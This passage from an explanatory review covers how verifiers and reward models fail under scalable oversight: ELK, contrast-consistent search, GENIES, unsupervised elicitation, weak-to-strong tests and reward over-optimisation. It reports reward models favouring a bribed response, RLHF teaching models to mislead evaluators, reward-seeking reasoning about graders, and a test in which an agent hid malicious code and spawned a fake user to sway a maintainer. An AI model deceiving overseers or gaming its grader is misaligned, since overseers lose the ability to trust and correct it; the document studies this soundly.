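ARC tests ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The case has to be possible but needn't be likely, because ARC wants methods that work however a model reasons internally. A method with a counterexample is therefore not guaranteed to work, but it may still work in practice.

One remedy is to collect labelled cases that a human simulator would get wrong. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool human observers, and then labels the case truthfully. If the operator exploits one software flaw out of a hundred that people could have thought of, the observers may well miss it, and a reporter that imitates them is penalised in training. But the reporter could imitate a more thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would get every training case right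 and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

A penalty on size is another way to favour the translator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs something more like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Christiano and colleagues reply that the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts become more foreign. If the predictor tracked individual atoms, for example, the entry for "diamond" might be very long. If the model of human reasoning takes up 10 megabytes, the penalty favours the translator when the dictionary takes 2 megabytes, but favours the simulator when the dictionary takes 50.

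They also considered penalising computing time, which could favour the translator because it can reuse work the predictor has already done. This fails if the training cases are so easy to reason about that simulating a person takes little computing time. They thought this approach more promising than most because well-chosen, harder training cases might give the translator a lasting advantage.

Checks for consistency across cases are harder to cheat. For example, two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that people can see the tampering in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and people who compare the answers may find that suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that has learned to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. ARC's researchers call their argument for this counterexample far from watertight, since keeping a false story consistent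 over many cases might take more computation than reporting the truth.

Other researchers try to read the answer from a model's internal activity. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns and others introduced in 2022, ends each question once with "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a pattern of internal activity that assigns probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two versions so as to minimise

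$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when one version gets no probability. A pattern that tracks truth can give 1 and 0, which makes the total zero, but so can a pattern that tracks whether a character mentioned in the prompt agrees with the claim. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Farquhar and others in which CCS tracked the character's agreement instead of the truth.

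The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to the vault, which is to detect predictions that arise in an abnormal way. Usually the predictor shows a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. If it shows one because somebody has hacked the camera, the prediction should come from a different internal process. However, this method might also flag a legitimate new way of protecting the diamond, because that could be unusual too.

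In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Early tests of what reward models learn

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) proposed testing reward models on changes that loosely resemble the move from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't, but where people can still know the answers. They built 69 *distribution shifts*, each pairing a set of training examples with a different set for testing. The reward model had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction, so guessing would be right half the time.

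Many of the results looked excellent. After training on Python programming, a reward model based on Meta's LLaMA-30B language model picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. That result alone would suggest that the reward model had learned what following an instruction means.

Other tests could reveal whether the reward model had learned something else. In a simplified version of one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that earned the money by disobeying the instruction. They also favoured common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

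Clymer and colleagues think the models partly judged responses by how closely they resembled pre-training text. They compared the LLaMA-30B reward model with a rule that picks the response that is more predictable to the original language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. It had apparently learned neither $T$ nor $H$, since no developer would approve of a response that takes a bribe.

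Fifteen of the most difficult shifts became the GENIES benchmark. The best method tested there, mass mean shift, uses a direction in the model's internal activity, and even it scored close to chance or worse on six of the fifteen. Ordinary fine-tuning generalised less well, but a developer who compared the two only on test examples of the same kind as the training examples would have chosen it, because it scored 94% on those against 86% for mass mean shift.

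These models are small and old by current standards. Larger versions did better on shifts that changed only the subject or difficulty, but on average they did no better on shifts designed to expose a wrong rule. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could pass all of their tests by imitating human judgments. GENIES can therefore show that a reward model has learned a rule other than $T$ or $H$, but a perfect score wouldn't show that it had learned $T$ instead of $H$.

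### Training that misleads the evaluator

When people reward a policy directly, it can learn what they accept even without a reward model. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training, and people accept all 60 correct answers. If they also accept 10 of the 40 wrong answers before training and 20 afterwards, the approval rate rises from 70% to 80%, although the model hasn't become more accurate.

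Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that this happens. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Developers of such a model would see rising scores and might reasonably think the training was working.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, from researchers at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reasoned openly about their evaluators without special prompting. It defines a *reward-seeker* as a model that aims for a good verdict from the grader instead of the behaviour its designers wanted. Reasoning about a grader is weak evidence of reward-seeking on its own, since a model trying to do a task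 properly may also reason about the grader to work out what the instructions mean.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that reinforcement learning from human feedback is only a temporary fix. Field explains this by saying that training rewards a high score and doesn't teach a model to really help people. Christiano also said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

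His example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code to complete a challenge, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. This shows that a current model can use deception to seek a person's approval when it needs it. It doesn't show that training on human approval caused the behaviour, because the challenge gave the agent a reason to get past the maintainer.

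*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that fixing exploitable rewards and building better graders will be useful for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Verifiers trained without human labels

If human labels pull a verifier towards approval, a developer could try to do without them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). A pre-trained model labels a set of examples itself, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

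$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

$y_i$ is the label for example $x_i$, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that label after seeing all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ is a weight. Labelling both 408 and 418 as correct answers to 17 × 24 would count as a contradiction. Labelling only 418 as correct would not, but the model would give that label a low probability if correct answers to other problems were labelled correct. With four labels, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.4 if the model gives each a probability of 90%, and about −2.8 if it gives each 50%.

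The search typically begins with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor starting point.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a Llama model trained on its own ICM labels was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% when trained on the correct labels. This is encouraging because popular belief and truth differ on such questions. But people already know the right answers, and the model had probably read many of them in pre-training.

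Another test used a task people are bad at, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, so in this case training without human labels didn't limit the model to human accuracy.

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, without human preference labels. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and trained the reward model on those labels. They used it to train an assistant with reinforcement learning over 250,000 attempts. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

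The scores came from a third reward model, which Anthropic uses in production. If that model had itself learned from human preferences, a high score may reflect human approval as much as truth. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can replace human labels in this kind of training, but much weaker evidence about whether the resulting verifier would stay correct where people can't check. People still had to choose the criteria, and Wen and colleagues think people would also have to confirm that the model interprets such criteria as intended.

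ICM can only find concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, but asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why methods like this work. It treats coherence as a form of simplicity, where a set of labels is simpler if the pre-trained model gives it a higher probability. A set with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Preferring short descriptions guards against rules that fit a few known labels by accident. But the objection to simplicity in the vault example applies here too. If a model trained on human writing predicts people's beliefs more easily than the truth, the most coherent set of labels may describe what people believe rather than what is true.

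Canavan and colleagues tested this danger by giving methods a more prominent feature to find. They took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and picked one of the two at random. In some tests a character in the prompt agreed with the chosen solution, and in others they added exclamation marks to it or changed its tense. They also tested the methods on the factual accuracy of statements with different political leanings.

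Most methods found the more prominent feature even when the prompt specified the other one. The tests included CCS and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. Another was a probe trained to compare the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers, in the hope that it would generalise to other tasks. None was reliable, and combining several helped only sometimes.

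Two further tests used less convenient datasets. In one, nearly all the training examples are safe computer commands, so a method may have almost no malicious ones to learn from. The other mixes mathematics with political opinions, and a good verifier should be confident only about the mathematics. All the existing methods did significantly worse under such conditions than on the usual datasets. A developer working on tasks beyond human ability might face all of these conditions at once, without correct answers to reveal the failure.

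Harris and colleagues keep the flawed feedback and tell the model how flawed it is. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned $s$ points, where $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and represented how easily the evaluator was swayed. If all values of $s$ are equally likely, agreeing earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting, so a model that doesn't know $s$ has no incentive to reject wrong answers. A model given a label stating how easily the evaluator is swayed can learn to agree with wrong answers only when doing so earns more than 1 point.

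After training, the researchers gave the model a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without labels, although in three of the nine runs the model still habitually agreed. A second experiment trained models on politically slanted articles and then asked for unbiased ones. The labels raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model scored 82.0% before any training on the slanted articles.

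In both experiments, the researchers had created the flaw and could describe it accurately. A developer training on human judgments of frontier research would have to describe mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

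## Judging harder problems and stronger generators

Nobody can label outputs beyond human ability, so researchers test verifiers on outputs that people can label and try to recreate the conditions the verifiers would face on harder ones.

### Stand-ins for the missing labels

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard | Train on easy problems, then test on harder ones with known answers | Whether skill learned on simple cases carries over to harder ones | Whether it carries over to problems nobody has solved |
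| Weak-to-strong | Train a strong model on labels from a weak one | Whether the strong model can outdo a flawed teacher | Whether it would also outgrow human mistakes |
| Delayed results | Record a verdict on an open question, then wait for the answer | Whether the verifier was right before people knew | Whether it is right about questions that stay open |

An easy-to-hard test represents a situation where people can judge easy problems reliably but can't help with hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the Millennium Prize problems as an example in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, since most had no known answer at the time. In a weak-to-strong test, a small model stands in for people who can label every problem but are often wrong. Research plans are closer to this second situation, because experts do judge them, sometimes badly.

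Tests that use delayed results come closest to the real situation, because no correct label exists when the verifier gives its verdict. In a related test by Epoch, AI research agents had to match a human invention they had never seen, but this measured their ability to invent rather than to judge. To test a verifier, researchers could record its verdicts on new proofs written in ordinary language, then wait until somebody formalised each proof or found a fatal error in it.

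Such a test would need to include failures, because published results are mostly successes and a verifier that approved everything would score well on them. It would also need many cases. On 50 claims, the measured accuracy of a verifier that is right 70% of the time has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so it could easily score 62% or 78%. The test would also be limited to questions that people settle within a year or two, which are probably easier to judge than those that stay open for decades.

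### Training on easy problems

The MATH dataset sorts competition problems into five levels of difficulty. Sun and colleagues used worked solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They trained reward models, including some that score every step of a solution, on the easy levels. They hoped that hard solutions are mostly made of steps that a model can learn to judge on easy problems.

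They tested this by having a language model write many solutions to each problem, then choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score from the reward model. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, while two give 15 and score 0.9 each. Majority voting would choose 12, but this weighted voting chooses 15, by 1.8 to 0.6. Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by a larger margin on the hard levels.

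The approach also worked in programming, though from a very low base. A reward model trained only on introductory problems scored 16 programs for each harder problem, and the highest-scoring one was chosen. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 3.3% to 10.7%, and of competition-level problems from zero to 3%.

Reinforcement learning against these reward models helped much less on hard problems. One model initially solved 28.2% of the easy test problems and 12.2% of the hard ones. After training on questions from all five levels, with a reward model scoring its steps, it solved 45.4% of the easy problems and 14.9% of the hard ones, a gain of about seven of the 260 hard problems. Training only on easy questions, with rewards for correct final answers, reached 14.1% on the hard problems, about two fewer solved.

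With better starting data, the best trained model reached 34.0% on the whole test, against 33.0% for an earlier model that had used answers from every level. Sun and colleagues count this as a success for easy supervision, and matching the earlier model with less information is impressive, but the one-point lead amounts to five problems out of 500. They also chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, which a developer couldn't do without answers to the hard problems.

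Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found stronger transfer in models that answer questions. They measured the *supervision gap recovered*:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, hard examples, or none. A model that scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy examples and 60% after training on hard ones has recovered 80% of the gap. Hase and colleagues usually found that models recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, on questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects.

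Easy examples can even be the better choice, because people label them more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that physicists who have or are pursuing doctorates can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised problems wrong.

Hase and colleagues explain the transfer by suggesting that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, for hard questions as well as easy ones. If so, the result is less encouraging for problems at the frontier, where the model may not have the knowledge at all. They also warn that performance may decline when the gap in difficulty is large enough. The gap between textbook problems and unsolved ones is much larger than the gap between high school and college.

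### Learning from a weak teacher

In a weak-to-strong test, researchers train a small model on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out what it could have achieved. They then calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

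If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student 76% and the copy with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023. The student models often outperformed their teachers, but the results were weaker for reward models than for other tasks. This matters for verifiers because reward models judge answers, while the other tasks mostly tested whether a model could find them.

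Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, returned to reward models, using teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. The teachers supplied probabilities, so the students could learn which labels were doubtful. (The reward-modelling set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) has the weak model simply pick a winner, which makes a 51% preference count as much as a 99% one.)

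Le and colleagues studied two families of models on six datasets of preferences about helpful or harmless answers. On new examples from the dataset used in training, ordinary weak-to-strong students beat their teachers in nine of twelve cases. The researchers then tested the students on other datasets of the same broad kind and called the transfer unstable, since the gains ranged from about zero to nearly six percentage points. But the students beat their teachers in 22 of these 24 comparisons, which is better than the paper's title suggests.

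Unfamiliar data hurt the students more than weak labels did. On the other datasets, the students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to weak supervision. A method that discourages large changes to the student's internal activity did best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but some students trained this way still did worse than their teachers on new data.

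The percentage of the gap recovered can be misleading. One student in this experiment recovered 1,537.5% of the gap because the teacher scored less than a tenth of a point below the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong tests may also make the real problem look easier than it is. A small model's mistakes are often failures to understand the task. A better model may be unlikely to reproduce these, but it may easily learn mistakes that are common in human writing. Le's experiment also treated the preference recorded in the dataset as the correct label, whether or not it was right.

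### Why verifiers reject right answers to hard problems

Harder problems and stronger generators often occur together, so Zhou and colleagues measured their effects separately. They used 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 12 benchmarks included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. Each model also acted as a verifier, judging samples of all the models' answers that contained equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible.

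Verifiers rejected more right answers as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% on the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers verifiers caught.

One cause is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two balls that now share a colour, out of the six in his bag, so the probability is one third. A small model answered correctly, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated one fifth and rejected the small model's answer.

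Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning. On hard problems, they found these mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer. The mistakes are therefore a major cause of these rejections, but most of the rejections remain unexplained.

A verifier that solves the question itself and compares answers can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. If the verifier and a mistaken generator each choose at random between the two wrong options, they agree half the time, and the verifier rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers with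 balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning questions with few options.

When a model checks its own work, the more common error can be accepting wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images and found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times as high when the answer was wrong as when it was right. At that ratio, a verifier that rejected 2% of right answers would accept about 53% of wrong ones. Verifiers that were less reliable overall were also more biased towards accepting. A likely reason self-checking favours acceptance is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, whereas a different model may make a different mistake and reject a right answer.

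### Why stronger generators' mistakes get through

Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other verifiers also caught fewer mistakes from stronger generators. They accepted right answers from stronger generators slightly more often, but this gain was much smaller than the drop in mistakes caught.

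Weaker models make mistakes that are easier to see. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two random choices from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier caught the contradiction. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently, so the solution looks sound unless the reader notices the omission. Zhou and colleagues had a model examine nearly 99,000 wrong answers, and it found fewer contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing conclusions in those from stronger generators.

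The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect of the generator's strength. The verifier and the stronger generator both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, while the weaker generator doesn't, and related models may miss the same errors. Zhou and colleagues cite another study that found verification particularly effective when the verifier and generator come from different families. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct solution is marked as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Neither problem easily explains why the pattern appears across nearly all verifiers and three kinds of task.

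Most of these models are far behind current ones, so the percentages won't carry over directly. Zhou and colleagues found the same two patterns with Qwen3-235B, a larger model, and with two models that reason at length before giving a verdict. The reasoning models caught more mistakes on easier problems, but they too had more trouble with mistakes made by stronger generators.

Another objection is that Zhou's verifiers were general-purpose models with no special training in judging. Such training can help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which general models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. But training doesn't remove the difficulty of judging stronger generators.

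In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine judges by applying three training methods to each of three models. Each judge had to pick the right one of two answers by the same generator. The training answers came from generators that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. All nine judges did worse on answers from stronger generators, which solved 42% to 50% of the problems, and neither a larger judge nor any particular training method reliably prevented the drop.

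Singh and colleagues also compared how well judges assessed new answers to questions from their training and answers to new questions. Almost every judge did worse on the new questions, even though the same generators wrote the answers. Part of what looked like skill in judging may therefore have been familiarity with particular problems, which wouldn't help at the frontier, where the important questions are new.

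### Hard problems and strong generators together

A policy working at the edge of human knowledge combines both difficulties. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

This is higher than $p$ only if $a$ is greater than $b$, meaning that the verifier accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones.

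Suppose half of the policy's answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of the right ones. If it also accepts 32% of wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did with the weaker generator, 74% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 83% of wrong answers, as it did with the stronger generator, 52% of the accepted answers are right, barely more than the 50% without a verifier. If it still accepts 83% of wrong answers but the problems are harder, so that it accepts only 51% of right answers, 38% of the accepted answers are right, which is worse than using no verifier.

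That last case is a warning, not a measurement. Gupta and Joshi quote the figures for difficulty and generator strength in the same sentence, which makes them look like results for one verifier. The fall from 68% to 17% is for Qwen2.5-72B, while the 49.0% and 0.6% probably come from Zhou's analysis of GPT-4o. The 49.0% also covers generators of all strengths, and verifiers recognise a strong generator's right answers more often. The real figure for the combination may therefore be less bad than 38%.

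The two errors would still harm training in different ways. When the verifier rejects correct answers, the policy gets no reward for its rare successes on hard problems, which it most needs to learn from. Song and colleagues suspected this had happened to their retrained models. A verifier that accepts well-argued mistakes rewards the policy for arguments whose flaws it can't detect. Making the verifier stricter to prevent this will usually cause it to reject more of the rare successes.

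### When a better verifier adds little

One remedy is to use a stronger model as the verifier, which works well on problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that models' ability to solve such problems correlated strongly with their ability to judge answers to them (above 0.9).

On harder problems, being better at solving no longer meant being better at verifying. Among mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Even Qwen3-32B failed too often for its own answers to be a dependable guide. Strong generators also reduced the advantage of a better verifier, because good and bad verifiers alike accepted most of the generators' mistakes.

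Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters for mathematics answers. The two gave similar results when problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong, but only because neither helped much. Filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most ten percentage points in these cases.

A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge another answer to it, for example by missing a flaw in a method different from its own. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy in judging answers differed by about ten points. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

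Changing the generator can be a better way to get good answers from existing models. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B, which is three times larger. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch. Reinforcement learning can't benefit from this for long, since it is meant to make the generator stronger.

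A verifier doesn't always have to be stronger than the generator. Sun's 7-billion-parameter reward models improved the answers of a 34-billion-parameter generator. The reward models had learned to judge individual steps, whereas Zhou's verifiers often solved the whole problem and compared answers. If no model can solve a problem, the verifier has no reliable answer to compare against. Checking the steps could still work if the verifier has learned to judge every kind of step the solution depends on.

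## Training against an imperfect verifier

A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of answers. During training, the verifier's scores change which answers the policy gives, so any kind of answer the verifier overrates becomes more common. An error that affects one benchmark answer in a hundred can eventually affect almost all of the policy's answers.

Picking the highest-scoring answer has some of this effect even without training. Suppose a verifier's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, so the scores look accurate on average on a benchmark. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 points above average, and half of that lead will be error, because an answer with a large error in its favour is more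 likely to come top.

The unusual outputs that training finds can also be the most valuable ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts AlphaGo's move 37 with an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. It argues that telling the two apart requires understanding what the user wants.

Benchmark accuracy is still a rough guide to how well a verifier will train a policy. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which training against judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training against judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also cite a learned verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers and trained a policy that scored only 0.8 points higher. Another reward model withstood deliberate attacks, but a policy trained against it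 still exploited it.

### How true reward rises and falls

Researchers had often noticed over-optimisation but rarely measured it, because tracking the true reward through a training run takes many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward and the smaller model's score as the proxy.

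They compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n*, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward over the starting policy was approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

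The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The true reward rises more steeply at first when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to fall earlier when $\beta$ is larger. For best-of-n, it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, and the true reward returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of 16, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

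Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though the improvement didn't follow a clear formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

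In the earlier example, where errors are independent, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average, so the true reward lags behind the proxy but never drops. As Gao and colleagues point out, the real errors must behave differently to produce the fall. One likely reason is that a reward model makes larger errors on outputs less like its training data, which would make the fall a failure of generalisation. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the "true" reward came from another language model with the same architecture as the proxies.

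### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer for a simplified model. Each possible output has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a random share $p$ of the outputs relevant. A dataset records which output is better in each of $M$ pairs, and $K$ is the most that the policy's KL divergence may reach. The average gain in true reward is then at most

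$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound depends on the smaller of the two bracketed quantities. $K$ matters because a policy that has to stay close to its starting point can't concentrate on the best outputs. The logarithm reflects the amount of data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, which grows very slowly with $N$.

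Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is large enough not to matter. A million comparisons include about 20,000 relevant outputs, which limits the gain to about 4.5σ. A trillion comparisons include about 20 billion relevant outputs, and the limit is 6.9σ. A million times as much data therefore raises the limit by only about 55%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. With a smaller $K$, the policy can't make full use of the data, and with a larger one it risks over-optimisation.

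The assumption of independent rewards is severe, because it means that learning that one proof is better than another reveals nothing about a third. A useful reward model can learn from some faulty proofs what a faulty step looks like and then recognise one in a new proof. The bound therefore shows how much comparisons help when very little generalises, and a verifier that generalises well could exceed it.

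Experiments with real reward models nevertheless showed similarly slow growth. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts and recorded the largest gain in gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that gain and a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%.

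These results support the slow growth more than they support the proposed explanation for it. The training comparisons didn't cover the test responses, so the model with independent rewards would predict no gain on them. The proxies must therefore have generalised, but returns to more data diminished steeply. This makes it less likely that developers can fix a verifier by collecting more labels of the same kind, though the experiments used a model's preferences and didn't train a policy.

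### Random errors

For a verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can summarise both kinds of error in one number, known as Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

$J$ equals the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, a coin toss has 0, and a verifier that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones has a negative $J$. The program that accepted any text containing "408" had a false positive rate of 1/5 and a false negative rate of 1/3, so its $J$ was about 0.47.

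Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistaken verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns $J$ more than a wrong one on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $s$, so the difference in advantage is $J/s$. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers $w$ changes at the rate

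$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. As long as $J$ is positive, random errors change only the speed. At a $J$ of 0.5, for example, training takes roughly twice as long.

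Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the test results at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
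| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

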